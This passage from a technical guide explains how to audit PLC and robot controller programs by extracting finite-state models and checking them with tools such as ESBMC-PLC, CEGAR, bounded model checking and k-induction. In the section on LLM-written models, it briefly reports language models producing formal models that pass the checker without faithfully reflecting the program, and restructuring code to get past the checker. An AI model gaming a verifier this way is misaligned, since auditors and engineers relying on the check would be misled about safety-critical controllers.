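The limit of 1023 comes from the converter, not the program, so the auditor has to add it. Without the limit, `adc` could take any value that its type allows. If the program declares its integers as 32-bit `DINT` values, a reading of 30,000,000 would give a product of 3 billion, which doesn't fit and wraps around to a negative number. The model would then leave the alarm off and open the inlet, and the checker would return a counterexample with a reading that the sensor can never produce.

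Declaring the integers as 16-bit `INT` causes a real fault. The largest `INT` value is 32,767, which gives 32 when divided by 1023. If the multiplication wraps at 16 bits, `percent` never reaches 80, so the alarm never comes on, and the inlet opens in the first scan and stays open. Checking a model with unlimited integers would miss this fault, so Dantas and colleagues give each integer the width that the standard prescribes.

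Misjudging which variables are inputs can be equally serious. If a translator kept the value of `adc` from scan to scan, `adc` would stay at its initial value of 0, and the requirement would hold only vacuously. The opposite mistake, such as giving `inlet` a random value at the start of each scan, is less harmful. The requirement would still hold, but the model would contain behaviours that the program doesn't have.

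ESBMC-PLC's design reflects this asymmetry. To identify inputs, it checks how the program declares a variable, then whether the variable has an input address. Finally, it treats any variable that the program reads but never writes as an input. It also gives new values to variables that another task may write, such as global variables, unless the user asserts that no other task writes them. If that assertion is wrong, verification can miss real violations, so the auditor should check it against the rest of the project.

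Suppose a version of the tank program lets operators set the alarm limit from a panel. The program only reads the limit, so the model allows it to take any value, including 1000 percent, and the check fails. The auditor should find out whether the panel actually rejects 1000 before dismissing this failure as unrealistic and restricting the limit to sensible values.

#### Order and time

The order of statements within a scan also matters. Dantas and colleagues use the example of a stairwell-light controller that comes with a commercial PLC board. Pressing a button should toggle the light. One instruction turns a stored variable on if it is off, and the next turns it off if it is on. When someone presses the button, the first instruction sets the variable and the second clears it in the same scan, so the button never turns the light on. A translator that applied both instructions to the old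 value would produce a model in which the button works.

In graphical programs, execution order can depend on the layout of the drawing. The exchange format for ladder diagrams stores boxes, wires and coordinates but not execution order, so ESBMC-PLC orders the outputs by their position, as the open-source editor Beremiz does. It rejects drawings in which the rows are too close together to determine the order.

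Timers add many states because their elapsed time carries over between scans. The light controller runs every 20 milliseconds and has a 20-second timer, so the elapsed time can take about a thousand values when measured in scans. Measuring in scans is exact if every scan takes the same time. If scan times vary, ESBMC-PLC can instead choose each scan's duration in milliseconds from a given range and add it to every running timer, which gives about 20,000 values for the same timer.

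#### Refusing what the translator cannot handle

ESBMC-PLC stops with a message at most constructs it doesn't support. The one known exception is a jump placed beside rungs in textual form, which the tool drops without a warning. Because it refuses programs with unsupported constructs, the tool accepted only 115 of 413 ladder programs from public GitHub repositories. For an audit, refusing programs is still much better than translating all 413 approximately, because nobody could tell which of the approximate models were wrong.

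An alternative is to check the C code that a PLC compiler generates from the program, which needs no new translator. Dantas and colleagues tried this with the same checker and the open-source compiler MATIEC. Checking the C code found nearly the same violations as ESBMC-PLC, but it proved only 2 of the 127 benchmark programs that ESBMC-PLC proved safe. Adding hand-written facts about the compiler's internal records recovered most of the other proofs. The generated C may therefore be good enough for finding bugs, but proofs are much easier with a model built around the scan.

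### Letting a language model write the model

Many robot programs use libraries and language features that no translator supports. An obvious alternative is to ask a language model to write the formal model, but there is little research on this. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) covers 34 peer-reviewed studies, only two of which recover models from code. Both extract data structures, such as class diagrams, rather than behaviour that a model checker could search. Preprints, which the review excluded, contain more relevant evidence.

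*Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Model-Bench, a set of 400 small Python programs taken from three well-known coding benchmarks. The task is to translate each program into TLA+, a language for describing state machines, so that its model checker, TLC, can run the result. The researchers removed programs that import anything beyond two simple libraries and had a language model rewrite features such as recursion and classes, so the remaining programs are easier to model than typical Python code.

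The evaluation covered eight open language models, each given three attempts per program with error messages as feedback. With two worked examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 performed best. It produced a model that passed the TLC model checker on the first attempt for 51.75 percent of programs, and within three attempts for 66.25 percent. Its average state similarity, which measures agreement with a reference model, was 49.55 percent. GPT-4o drafted the reference models, and three programmers spent two months correcting them.

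State similarity is the share of the reference model's states that also occur in the generated model. It doesn't account for transitions or extra states, so a model with the right states in the wrong order gets a perfect score. For example, the correct model of the faulty tank program, which closes the inlet only when `percent > 80`, has four states, one of which violates the requirement. A generated model with just the other three would score 75 percent, well above DeepSeek-V3's average, but would leave out the program's only fault.

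The exact calculation is also somewhat unclear. By the printed definition, two states match if every value in the generated state also occurs in the reference state, regardless of variable names. In the paper's example, the generated state has an extra variable whose value doesn't occur in the reference state, yet the researchers count the two as a full match.

Even with these weaknesses, the measure shows that passing the checker is poor evidence of a faithful model. Without the two worked examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 still produced a passing model for 61 percent of programs within three attempts, but its average similarity fell to 4.38 percent.

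Preparing the code with ordinary software helped. The software used fixed rules to rewrite each Python function as a flat loop with a numbered block for each step, which is close to how TLA+ describes behaviour. DeepSeek-V3's similarity rose to 68.54 percent, while the share of programs with a passing model in three attempts fell to 56 percent. For an audit, the gain in similarity matters more than the drop in passing models. Chen and colleagues suggest that the language models had fewer opportunities to get past the checker by restructuring the whole program.

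The feedback loop would be risky in an audit. The Python programs in Model-Bench pass their tests, so when a generated model violates one of those tests, the model is wrong and should change. In an audit, the program may be wrong. If the loop reports a violated requirement as an error to fix, the language model may remove the behaviour the auditor is looking for from the generated model. It's safer to send back only syntax errors and crashes, and to keep the requirement out of the prompt.

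In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had language models translate plans written in English into input for the model checker NuSMV. Errors prevented a verdict for 34.61 percent of GPT-4o's outputs and 6.87 percent of GPT-5's. In the remaining cases, GPT-5's translations led to the correct verdict 95.89 percent of the time, but GPT-5 was right 99.59 percent of the time when asked directly whether the plan was valid. Some of its formal models also passed the check without fully reflecting the plan. The language models in this test are old, and newer ones probably do better.

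These results are about plans, not code. A model written from a description can't show whether the program follows that description. *LAD-VF* (2025), in which a language model writes a NuSMV automaton directly from a robot's task, has the same limitation.

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could generate models of real system code. The eleven systems included a spinlock (a simple mechanism that lets one thread at a time use a resource) and several implementations of Raft, a protocol that keeps a group of servers in agreement. The tests checked whether each generated model could reproduce recorded runs of the code, which is more informative than checking whether the model runs. Language models did well on the spinlock, which has 213 lines of source code, but had limited success with Raft, where one implementation has 2,159. Many controllers are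 closer to the spinlock in size, but timers and arithmetic may make them harder to model than their length suggests.

The generated model of the spinlock tests the lock and takes it in a single step, which is correct because the code uses a processor instruction that does both at once. If the code used separate instructions, two threads could both find the lock free, and a one-step model would hide the bug. This mistake is easy to make, so a reviewer should check whether something else could happen partway through each modeled step in the real program.

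Despite these problems, a language model can help find faults. If checking the finite-state model it extracts produces a counterexample, the auditor can replay that run on the real program, and any violation there is real regardless of how the model was extracted. If the check passes, there is no counterexample to replay, so the auditor cannot confirm the result this way.

Combining a language model with fixed rules may work better than either alone. Newcomb and Ochoa report that several studies use the language model only to identify elements such as states and events, and build the formal model with ordinary code. An auditor could do the same with a Modex-style table. The language model would draft the entries that specify how to treat each statement, a person would review them, and a program would build the formal model from the table. The reviewer would then judge one statement at a time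 instead of comparing a long program with a long model.

### What to record about an extraction

Whatever the method, the auditor should be able to fill in a table like this one, which covers the tank program and the repaired robot program:

| Item | Tank program | Robot program |
|---|---|---|
| Constructs handled | assignments, integer arithmetic, comparisons, `IF` | calls, `while` |
| Any other construct | extraction stops and names it | extraction stops and names it |
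| Inputs | `adc`, from 0 to 1023 according to the converter's data sheet | *pedestrian*, free to change at every step |
| Kept between steps | `inlet`, initially `FALSE` | position in the program |
| Dropped | exact readings, replaced by three ranges | duration of the turn |
| Number format | 32-bit integers | none |
| One step | one scan | one call |

Each entry in the "dropped" row needs a reason. The exact readings are safe to drop because the program treats all readings within a range alike. The duration of the turn is safe to drop only if the requirement concerns commands rather than motion. If the extractor drops a variable used in a condition, the entry should also state whether the model now allows that condition to be either true or false.

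The auditor should also keep the source file, the extracted model and the exact version of the translator. If the translator is a language model, keeping the prompt isn't enough, because the same prompt can produce a different extracted model next time.

As with the specification, planting a fault is a good way to test the extractor. The auditor changes the closing condition in the tank's source code to `percent > 80` and extracts the model again. The new model should have four states instead of three. For the robot, changing `while` back to `if` should make Stop lead to Move even when a pedestrian is present. If the extracted model stays the same, the extractor has missed a change that affects the controller's behavior.

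## What a finite-state model leaves out

Extractors drop details such as the exact sensor reading or the duration of a turn. Dropping a detail may not change the verdict, but it can also make the checker report a violation that the controller can't produce or miss one that it can produce. To tell which has happened, an auditor needs to know how the program's states correspond to the model's.

### Matching the program's steps

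An abstraction is a map *h* from the program's states, called concrete states, to the model's states, called abstract states. For the tank, *h* sends every concrete state with the inlet open and a reading below 819 to Filling. Two concrete states may share an abstract state only if every atomic proposition in the specification has the same truth value in both, as in the three-state table.

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, derive the model's transitions from the same map. The model has a transition from *a* to *b* if at least one concrete state in *a* has a transition to at least one concrete state in *b*. A model built this way simulates the program, which means that there is a simulation relation between their states. Such a relation meets three conditions:

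- Related states satisfy the same atomic propositions.
- Every initial state of the program has a related initial state in the model.
- If a concrete state *s* can step to *t*, every abstract state related to *s* can step to some abstract state related to *t*.

Pairing each concrete state *s* with *h*(*s*) satisfies all three conditions. For example, when the tank's reading jumps from 300 to 850, the model goes from Filling to Full. The definition requires the model to match every step of the program, but not the reverse, so the model may have transitions that the program lacks.

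### Which verdicts carry over

If a run *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, … of the program violates a formula, then *h*(*s*₀), *h*(*s*₁), *h*(*s*₂), … is a run of the model, because every step has a match. This run also violates the formula, because the same propositions hold at each position. An exhaustive search of the model would therefore find a violation, so if it finds none, the program has no violating run. The argument works for every universal property, meaning one that must hold on all traces. All the formulas with G, X and F so far are universal properties.

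If the model over-approximates the program, a pass carries over to the program, but a failure might not, because the violating run may use a transition that the program lacks. With an under-approximation, such as a set of recorded test runs, any violation is real, but a pass leaves other runs unchecked.

Some requirements demand only that something remains possible, for example that an operator can reset the controller. One suitable run is enough to satisfy such an existential property, so the roles of the two approximations switch:

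| Result of the check | Over-approximation | Under-approximation |
|---|---|---|
| All runs satisfy the property | true of the program | true only of the runs in the model |
| Some run violates the property | needs a replay on the program | true of the program |
| Some run reaches the goal | needs a replay on the program | true of the program |
| No run reaches the goal | true of the program | true only of the runs in the model |

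The third row affects the precaution against vacuous passes. A counterexample to G ¬*high* is supposed to show that high readings can occur. If the model is an over-approximation, this counterexample may be spurious, so the auditor should replay it too.

Grumberg, in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, gives an example that combines both kinds of property: from every reachable state, a reset state can be reached. Neither approximation is enough to prove this. The verdict does carry over if the steps match in both directions, so that whenever the model can step from *a* to *b*, every concrete state in *a* can step to some concrete state in *b*. This stronger relation is called a bisimulation. It holds for the three-state tank model because, from any concrete state in Holding, a suitable reading leads to each of the three abstract states. Checking the model therefore gives the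 right answer to "can the inlet always open again?", as long as the real sensor can deliver every reading from 0 to 1023.

A liveness property must hold on every run, so if it holds for an over-approximation, which includes every run of the real system, it also holds for the real system. However, false alarms are common because merging states can create loops that the real system doesn't have. Clarke and colleagues use the example of a traffic light that goes from green to yellow to red. If the model merges green and yellow into a single state, "go", it can stay in "go" forever, so the property "the light always turns red again" fails in the model although it is true of the real light.

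Timers cause the same problem. The stairwell-light controller has about a thousand possible values of elapsed time. Merging them into a single state "running" allows a run in which the timer never expires. Splitting that state value by value would work, but slowly. Jhala and Majumdar (2009), in *Software Model Checking*, describe a better method that uses a ranking function, a quantity that decreases with every step and can't decrease forever. Here, the remaining time can serve as the ranking function. Other false loops come from the environment, for example if the model can delay a network message indefinitely. An auditor can exclude these by assuming that the message eventually arrives, but must justify this assumption, just like the one that someone draws water from the tank.

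The liveness argument also assumes the program never stops. If the real controller halts, the awaited event may never happen even though the model passed.

### A false alarm in the tank model

The three ranges of the tank model are exact, but automatic tools usually start with less information. In predicate abstraction, a tool tracks whether a few chosen conditions, called predicates, are true and discards the underlying numbers. For the tank, the program uses the predicate *p*, which means `percent >= 80`, and the requirement uses *q*, which means `adc >= 819`. The alarm part of the requirement is G(*q* → *alarm*).

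The line that sets the alarm becomes `alarm := p`. If the tool treats *p* and *q* as unrelated, each new reading can make either of them true or false:

| *q* | *p* | Alarm | Requirement | Can the code produce this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | off | holds | yes |
| false | true | on | holds | no |
| true | false | off | fails | no |
| true | true | on | holds | yes |

The checker returns the third row as a one-scan counterexample. To replay it, the auditor needs a reading of at least 819 for which `percent` is below 80. No such reading exists, because 819 is the lowest reading that gives 80 percent, so the counterexample is spurious. Adding the fact *q* → *p* to the model removes the third row, and the requirement then holds.

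The second row is also impossible, but it causes no problem here. It would make a requirement against needless alarms, G(*alarm* → *high*), fail until the auditor also added *p* → *q*.

The fact *q* → *p* is valid only if the integers are wide enough to hold `adc * 100`. With 16-bit integers, `percent` never reaches 80, so the third row is a real fault. An auditor who replays the counterexample by hand, or on a desktop computer with wider integers, would wrongly dismiss it. Adding *q* → *p* would then remove real behaviour from the model and make the faulty program pass. Each fact added during refinement therefore needs a proof that uses the device's number format.

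A tool might treat *p* and *q* as unrelated because working out exactly which combinations can occur may take time that grows exponentially with the number of predicates. Jhala and Majumdar explain that SLAM and BLAST, two model checkers for C programs, use a faster approximation that ignores relations between predicates. In the tank program, *p* and *q* are either both true or both false, but this approximation has to allow all four rows because each predicate can be true or false.

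### Refinement as an automatic loop

The procedure for the tank is an instance of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, often shortened to CEGAR. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, presented it as an automatic method with four steps:

1. Build a first model in which concrete states share an abstract state if no condition in the program or the specification distinguishes them.
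2. Check the model. If the specification holds, the program satisfies it, and the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, replay the counterexample on the program. If the replay succeeds, the violation is real, and the loop ends.
4. If the replay fails, split an abstract state so that this counterexample disappears, and return to step 2.

The replay follows whole sets of concrete states. In an example from the later paper by Clarke and colleagues, the model groups a variable's values, 1 to 12, into 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12. The counterexample passes through the four groups in order. In the program, the values 1, 2 and 3 can lead to 4, 5 and 6, but these lead only to 9 in the third group. The replay fails because 9 has no step to the last group. The model has a transition from the third group to the last only because 7 can step there, and the program never reaches 7. The refinement therefore has to separate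 7 from 9, while 8 can go with either.

Finding the split that gives the smallest model is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in all cases. The researchers used a faster method that gives good but not always optimal splits. They applied it to a Fujitsu multimedia processor design with about 500 one-bit memory cells, which two existing model checkers couldn't handle. Their tool found a subtle error in the design after only three refinement steps.

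If a program has finitely many states, the loop must eventually end, because every split makes a group smaller and each group contains at least one state. But this guarantee may not help much in practice for a program with several 32-bit variables, each of which can take more than four billion values.

If the variables are unbounded, the refinement loop may never end. Jhala and Majumdar describe a program that is correct because its two counters, *x* and *y*, are always equal. A simple refinement method adds the predicates *x* = 0 and *y* = 0, then *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, and so on. Each pair excludes counterexamples with one number of iterations of the program's loop, but the method never finds *x* = *y*. As *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) explains, a refinement step can exclude error paths of one length and leave those of other lengths.

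One remedy is to try predicates with small constants first, which finds *x* = *y* directly in this example. An auditor could also propose *x* = *y* by hand, for example when the counters track bottles entering and leaving a machine. The tool should then prove it rather than assume it. If the loop still doesn't end, the audit has no verdict for that requirement.

### Common losses and the errors they cause

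CEGAR refines a model against a formal description of the program, so it can't recover anything that this description already omits. Six omissions are common in controller models:

| Left out or simplified | What this can hide | What this can invent | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric values | overflow on the device | readings that the sensor can't deliver | use the device's integer width and a documented range for each input |
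| Elapsed time | states that occur only with certain scan times | timers that expire too early or never | allow a range of scan times and keep the timers |
| Interrupts and task order | values that change during a scan | interruptions that the scheduler prevents | model the tasks and their priorities, or show that they share no variables |
| Exceptions | what happens after a fault | faults that can't occur | prove that no fault occurs, or add a "stopped" state |
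| Library calls | effects of a call outside its declared outputs | outputs that the function never produces | start with arbitrary outputs, then use a tested model of the function |
| Plant dynamics | sensor faults, if the model limits how readings change | sudden changes that the plant can't make | start with free inputs, then add limits supported by plant data |

An extracted model can have several of these problems at once. If some of them omit behaviour the program has and others add behaviour it lacks, the model is neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation. A pass on the model then proves nothing about the program, and a failure still has to be replayed on the program to confirm that it is real.

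#### Numeric values

For ESBMC-Arduino, Dantas and colleagues checked 123 PLC programs by other developers for overflow in 16-bit arithmetic. Without limits on the inputs, the checker falsely flagged 54 programs. It allowed readings such as −32,764, which no converter on these boards can deliver. When the researchers limited each input to the range its hardware can produce, all 54 alarms disappeared and the earlier proofs still held. The tool also detected the real overflow faults that the researchers built into test programs, but they consider such faults rare in the public programs they could analyse.

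The tool works out each range from the input's address and a description of the board. The range is correct only if the value comes from the board's converter. If another device sends the reading over a network, the variable might hold any value its type allows, and restricting it to the range 0 to 1023 would hide real behaviour.

#### Elapsed time

Models of PLC programs often assume that every scan takes the same time. *K-ESBMC* (2026), a formal definition of ladder diagrams for testing verification tools, advances each timer by one fixed interval per scan. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025), a case study on safety software from the research centres CERN and GSI, fixes the scan time at 100 milliseconds. It argues that the exact scan time is irrelevant there because what matters is when the timer's output switches on.

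A model that fixes the scan time can hide a fault in some programs. For example, a controller might start two timers at once, one to start a pump after 250 milliseconds and the other to open the pump's valve after 300. The pump must never run against a closed valve. If the model fixes the scan time at 100 milliseconds, both timers expire in the third scan and the requirement holds. With scans of 50 milliseconds, the pump starts in the fifth scan and the valve opens in the sixth, so the pump runs against a closed valve for one scan.

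ESBMC-PLC's option to vary the scan time would expose the fault if the chosen range included 50 milliseconds. However, the theorem Dantas and colleagues use to relate the tool's models to the original programs does not cover its timing mode.

Deleting timers from a model is worse than simplifying them. If a motor should start ten seconds after a warning horn, a model without the timer shows the motor starting immediately, which never happens, and leaves out the delayed start. ESBMC-GraphPLC, an earlier tool from the same group, dropped timer blocks from the conditions in a ladder diagram. Dantas and colleagues removed this limitation in ESBMC-PLC+.

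#### Interrupts and task order

The scan-cycle model assumes that nothing changes while the program runs. But many PLCs run several tasks, and an urgent task can interrupt a slower one. Suppose a fast task reads the tank's level and computes `percent`, while a slow task sets the alarm and then the inlet. The first reading is 800, which gives 78 percent, so the slow task turns the alarm off. The fast task then interrupts it with a reading of 850, which gives 83 percent. When the slow task resumes, it closes the inlet. The scan ends with the alarm off, even though the latest reading is high.

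To reveal this, the model has to let `percent` change between the two lines. Giving it one arbitrary value at the start of each scan isn't enough. A model that allows a change between any two lines covers every possible interruption, but it may also include some that the scheduler prevents. To exclude those, it needs the tasks' priorities and start times. Dantas and colleagues mention work by Lee and Bae that formalises Structured Text programs whose tasks can interrupt each other.

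The delay may not matter. If the slow task runs again within milliseconds, the alarm comes on almost immediately, and the plant engineer may prefer to relax the requirement.

#### Exceptions

The theorem about ESBMC-PLC relates the program to the model only up to the first scan that divides by zero. This limit doesn't affect the original tank program, which always divides by 1023. It would matter if the program divided by a full-scale sensor value entered from a panel and a technician typed 0. Depending on the PLC and its settings, the program might then stop, jump to an error routine or continue with a substitute value. If it stops and the outputs keep their last state, an open inlet stays open while the tank fills.

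The simplest remedy is to add a second requirement that the divisor is never zero. If the checker can't prove it, the model needs a state for the stopped controller, with the output values that the PLC's manual specifies. The same applies to the watchdog, a timer that stops the PLC when a scan takes too long. Robot programs can be more dangerous, because an exception may end the program while the robot continues to execute its last velocity command.

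#### Library calls

Vendors often supply function blocks without readable source code. ESBMC-PLC+ warns about a vendor-specific block and lets the block's result take any value. This is an over-approximation if the block affects the program only through that result. If the block also writes to shared memory, the model may miss a violation.

Modeling protected functions as having arbitrary outputs often causes false alarms, so the CERN-GSI researchers replaced these functions with code written for the model. To test the replacement for one block, they ran it for several scans and had a checker compare its error output with the vendor's timing diagram. Inputs that the test didn't set could take any value. The test is useful but covers only the situations in the diagram.

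#### Plant dynamics

Most scan-cycle models don't model the plant or constrain the inputs, so the tank's level can jump from empty to full in ten milliseconds. This is safe for universal properties, but a requirement that the inlet never open and close in consecutive scans would fail in the model, for instance if the level read 300 and then 850.

An auditor could exclude this by assuming that the reading changes by at most five units per scan. The water level may well stay within this limit, but the sensor reading might not. A loose wire can make the reading jump from 300 to 1023 in one scan, and the model would no longer cover the program's response. It's therefore better to use such a limit only for requirements that need it and to check all others with free inputs.

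Requirements about the plant itself, such as "the tank never overflows", need a joint model of controller and plant.

### Reductions in PLCverif

PLCverif, an open-source tool from CERN, translates Siemens PLC programs into a model, simplifies it and passes it to one of several checkers. Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez (2022), in *PLCverif*, describe several simplifications, which differ in how they affect the verdict:

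| Simplification | If the check passes | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reductions before the check | carries over for the given requirement | carries over for the given requirement |
| Functions replaced by arbitrary outputs (under consideration in 2022) | carries over | needs a replay |
| Partial execution of loops in the checker CBMC | covers only a limited number of scans | needs a replay |

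The second method, which resembles CEGAR, starts with all functions replaced. If the checker finds a violation that the real functions can't produce, the method restores one function and repeats the check. For the replays, PLCverif can write the values of all variables in a counterexample to a file, which an engineer can load into a simulator or a real PLC.

The reductions in the first row remove parts of the program that can't influence the requirement. Cone-of-influence reduction, a common technique, keeps only the variables that the requirement mentions and those that can affect them, directly or indirectly. For G(*high* → *alarm*), these are `alarm`, `percent` and `adc`, so the `IF` statement that controls the inlet can be removed. The full tank requirement also mentions *closed*, so the model used to check it has to keep that statement. A reduced model is therefore valid only for the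 requirement it was built for.

The reduction also depends on a correct analysis of which variables affect each other. In Siemens PLCs, the memory word MW10 consists of the bytes MB10 and MB11. An analysis that treats them as three separate variables could remove an assignment to MB11 even though it changes MW10. Removing a loop is also risky if the loop might never finish, since the real PLC would hang while the reduced model continues. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on industrial control programs and defences against them, notes that it was unclear whether reductions could undermine security. To test a reduction, an auditor can plant a fault in code that the tool removed, such as an assignment that changes the alarm through an overlapping address, and rerun the whole process. If the requirement still passes, the reduction has removed code that matters.

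## Running the check and reading the verdict

A model checker gives one of three answers about a requirement. "Safe" means that no run of the model violates it, "unsafe" comes with a counterexample, and "unknown" means that the checker couldn't decide. Tools can label the same kind of result differently. Suppose a checker searches the first 20 scans of a program and finds no violation. ESBMC-PLC, the checker for ladder diagrams by Dantas and colleagues, reports UNKNOWN, because the scan loop never ends and no finite number of scans covers it. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BMC-Agent, a checker for low-level system code that records the same kind of result as "verified clean". Both labels are correct as their tools define them. But if each scan takes 20 milliseconds, the search covers only 0.4 seconds of operation, and an auditor who copied only "verified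 clean" would imply that the result holds for years of operation.

ESBMC-PLC has a fourth label, REFUSED, for programs outside the part of the language it supports. It also marks a SAFE verdict as vacuous if the condition the requirement depends on can never occur.

Two of the tool's requirement types are easy to misread. A reachability requirement is for checking whether some condition can occur, and the tool reports a VIOLATION when it finds a run in which it does, which is usually the result the auditor wants. A response requirement limits how many scans in a row a trigger may hold without a response, and the count restarts whenever the trigger disappears. Suppose a pump must stop within three scans of a high-pressure signal. If the signal drops out every third scan, the count never exceeds two, so the pump can run forever without a violation.

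### Searching sets of states

A six-step rinsing cycle is small enough to compare the main search methods by hand. The variable `n` starts at 0 and has three bits, so it can hold values from 0 to 7. The program runs once per scan:

```
IF n = 5 THEN
    n := 0;
ELSE
    n := n + 1;
END_IF;
```

The requirement is G(*n* ≠ 7), because other code opens a drain when `n` is 7.

Symbolic model checking handles whole sets of states at once. It starts with {0}, adds every state reachable in one scan to get {0, 1}, and repeats this until it has {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. Another scan adds nothing, so this set contains every reachable state. The value 7 isn't in it, so the program is safe for any number of scans.

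The checker NuSMV and its successor nuXmv can store such a set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph of yes-or-no questions about single bits. A BDD can represent millions of states with a few nodes if the set is regular, but it can also become very large, especially when a program has several timers or other wide integers.

### Bounded model checking

Armin Biere and colleagues introduced bounded model checking in 1999 as a way to avoid these diagrams. The checker chooses a depth *k*, makes a copy of `n` for each scan, and writes one formula:

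*n*₀ = 0 ∧ step(*n*₀, *n*₁) ∧ … ∧ step(*n*ₖ₋₁, *n*ₖ) ∧ (*n*₀ = 7 ∨ … ∨ *n*ₖ = 7)

Here step(*x*, *y*) means that one scan changes `n` from *x* to *y*. A solver looks for values that make the whole formula true. Any it finds are a counterexample. If there are none, no run violates the requirement within *k* scans.

Suppose a typing error changed the 5 in the program to 7. The counter then reaches 7 in the seventh scan, so a search to depth 6 finds nothing and a search to depth 7 returns a counterexample. In the stairwell-light controller, a fault that appears only when the timer expires is about 1,000 scans away, so a search to depth 20 would also miss it.

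A bounded run that finds no violation is a proof if *k* scans are enough to reach every reachable state. The tank program needs two scans, and the version that closes the inlet only when `percent > 80` passes at depth 1 but fails at depth 2. However, someone has to establish the necessary depth first, and timers can make it far greater than a solver can handle.

### *k*-induction

Mary Sheeran, Satnam Singh and Gunnar Stålmarck described a way to extend a bounded search to a full proof in 2000. Their method, *k*-induction, has two parts:

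- **Base case:** the first *k* states of every run satisfy the requirement.
- **Inductive step:** whenever *k* consecutive states satisfy the requirement, the next state does too. The *k* states may start anywhere, even in a state that the program never reaches.

If both parts hold, the base case covers the start of the run and the inductive step extends it one scan at a time, without end. For the original counter, the method needs *k* = 2:

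| *k* | Base case | Inductive step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | holds, because `n` starts at 0 | fails, because 6 satisfies the requirement but leads to 7 | unknown |
| 2 | holds, because the first two values are 0 and 1 | holds, because only 6 leads to 7 and nothing leads to 6 | safe |

The program never reaches 6, so the failure at *k* = 1 doesn't reveal a fault in it. An auditor should therefore not treat a failed inductive step as a counterexample, because only a failed base case gives a run that starts from the initial state.

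A small change to the program makes the method fail for every *k*. If `n` advances only when an input called `pulse` is on, it can stay at 6 for as long as `pulse` is off, so the sequence 6, 6, …, 6, 7 breaks the inductive step. One remedy is to require all states in the window to be different. Another is to prove the stronger requirement *n* ≤ 5, which rules out 7 and needs only *k* = 1, because it holds at the start and after every scan that begins with *n* ≤ 5. IC3, also known as property-directed reachability, searches for such stronger statements automatically. Dantas and colleagues describe it as effective when the program's state is purely Boolean.

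A tool's version of *k*-induction may be weaker than the textbook one. Every proof in the evaluation of ESBMC-PLC finished at *k* = 2, but Dantas and colleagues explain that the inductive step in ESBMC, the underlying checker, proves only requirements that a single scan preserves. The requirement *n* ≤ 5 qualifies, but *n* ≠ 7 doesn't, even without the `pulse` input. In two families of test programs whose requirements depend on a longer history, the tool found the faults but proved none of the correct programs safe.

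For timers, ESBMC-PLC can add helpful facts itself. It assumes each fact at the start of every scan, but also checks it before the loop and at the end of every scan, so a false fact can't produce a wrong SAFE verdict. With these facts, it proved exact deadlines for single timers of up to 20 seconds. An auditor who adds a fact by hand should have the tool check it the same way.

If the verdict remains unknown, a different engine may help, because BDDs and solvers have trouble with different programs. A longer time limit or a smaller model might also be enough. If none of these works, the requirement has no verdict, and the auditor needs other evidence for it.

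### Replaying and sorting a counterexample

An unsafe verdict needs some work before anyone changes the code, because the fault may be in the program, the specification or the model. A practical procedure is:

1. Check whether the sensors and the network can deliver the inputs in the counterexample. If they can't, the model allows too much.
2. Run the real program with these inputs, from the same initial state and with the device's integer widths and scan times. Compare all variables after every scan.
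3. If a value differs from the counterexample, the model is wrong. The first scan with a difference usually shows which construct the translator misread.
4. If the program reproduces the run, ask someone who knows the plant whether the behaviour is acceptable. If it is, the specification is wrong. If it isn't, the code is wrong.

The ESBMC-PLC study includes an example of each kind of fault. For the stairwell light, an engineer's first requirement might be that the light is on only while the motion sensor or the manual switch is on. The checker finds a violation in two scans, in which the sensor turns on and then off but the timer keeps the light on. A stairwell light is supposed to stay on for a while after movement stops, so the requirement is wrong. A better one limits how long the light stays on after the last movement.

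The same counterexample also shows evidence of a code fault. Both push buttons go on in the first scan, yet the variable that should switch the light on manually stays off, because the toggle clears itself in the same scan. The formula contains the variable but not the buttons, so it doesn't test whether pressing a button works. An auditor who looks only for the cause of the violation could miss this fault. ESBMC-PLC also warns about the two conflicting instructions.

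The third example is a textbook program that prevents a motor from running forwards and backwards at once. The researchers' benchmark wrongly listed it as faulty because a translator produced a false counterexample by reading each output's value from the previous scan. On a real PLC, the second rung reads the first output after the first rung has written it, so the two directions never run together.

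This wrong label went uncorrected partly because the benchmark used *k*-induction for programs expected to be safe and a 20-scan search for those expected to fail. The search found no violation in the motor program, but it couldn't prove the program safe. When Dantas and colleagues later ran *k*-induction on all programs with a safety property, the tool proved the motor program safe. An auditor can avoid the same mistake by choosing the engine before deciding what verdict to expect.

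For code with many functions, part of the sorting can be automated. BMC-Agent checks each function separately and replaces some of the functions called by that function with short descriptions of their results. When it finds a counterexample, it first puts the real functions back and repeats the check with the same inputs. Then it works upwards through the callers to see whether each can supply the inputs. Sun and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that one run can make all the calls, because each call is checked separately, so the tool also compiles and runs a test that starts from the highest available caller. Finally, fixed rules and a language model judge whether the case is realistic.

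### How the checkers perform on PLC programs

Dantas and colleagues tested ESBMC-PLC on 241 ladder-diagram programs with known expected verdicts and a limit of 120 seconds per run. They had written 217 of the programs themselves:

| Result | Own programs | Programs by others |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 207 | 10 |
| SAFE, but with an arithmetic overflow | 0 | 7 |
| Refused | 10 | 7 |
| Unknown or wrong | 0 | 0 |

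The tool gave no wrong verdicts, which is encouraging, but the second column is probably a better guide to what an auditor will encounter. The tool gave a correct verdict for fewer than half of the programs by other people. One run also isn't enough, because ESBMC can't check for overflow and perform the inductive step at the same time. The researchers used a separate 20-scan search for overflow, without which all seven programs with overflows would have looked safe.

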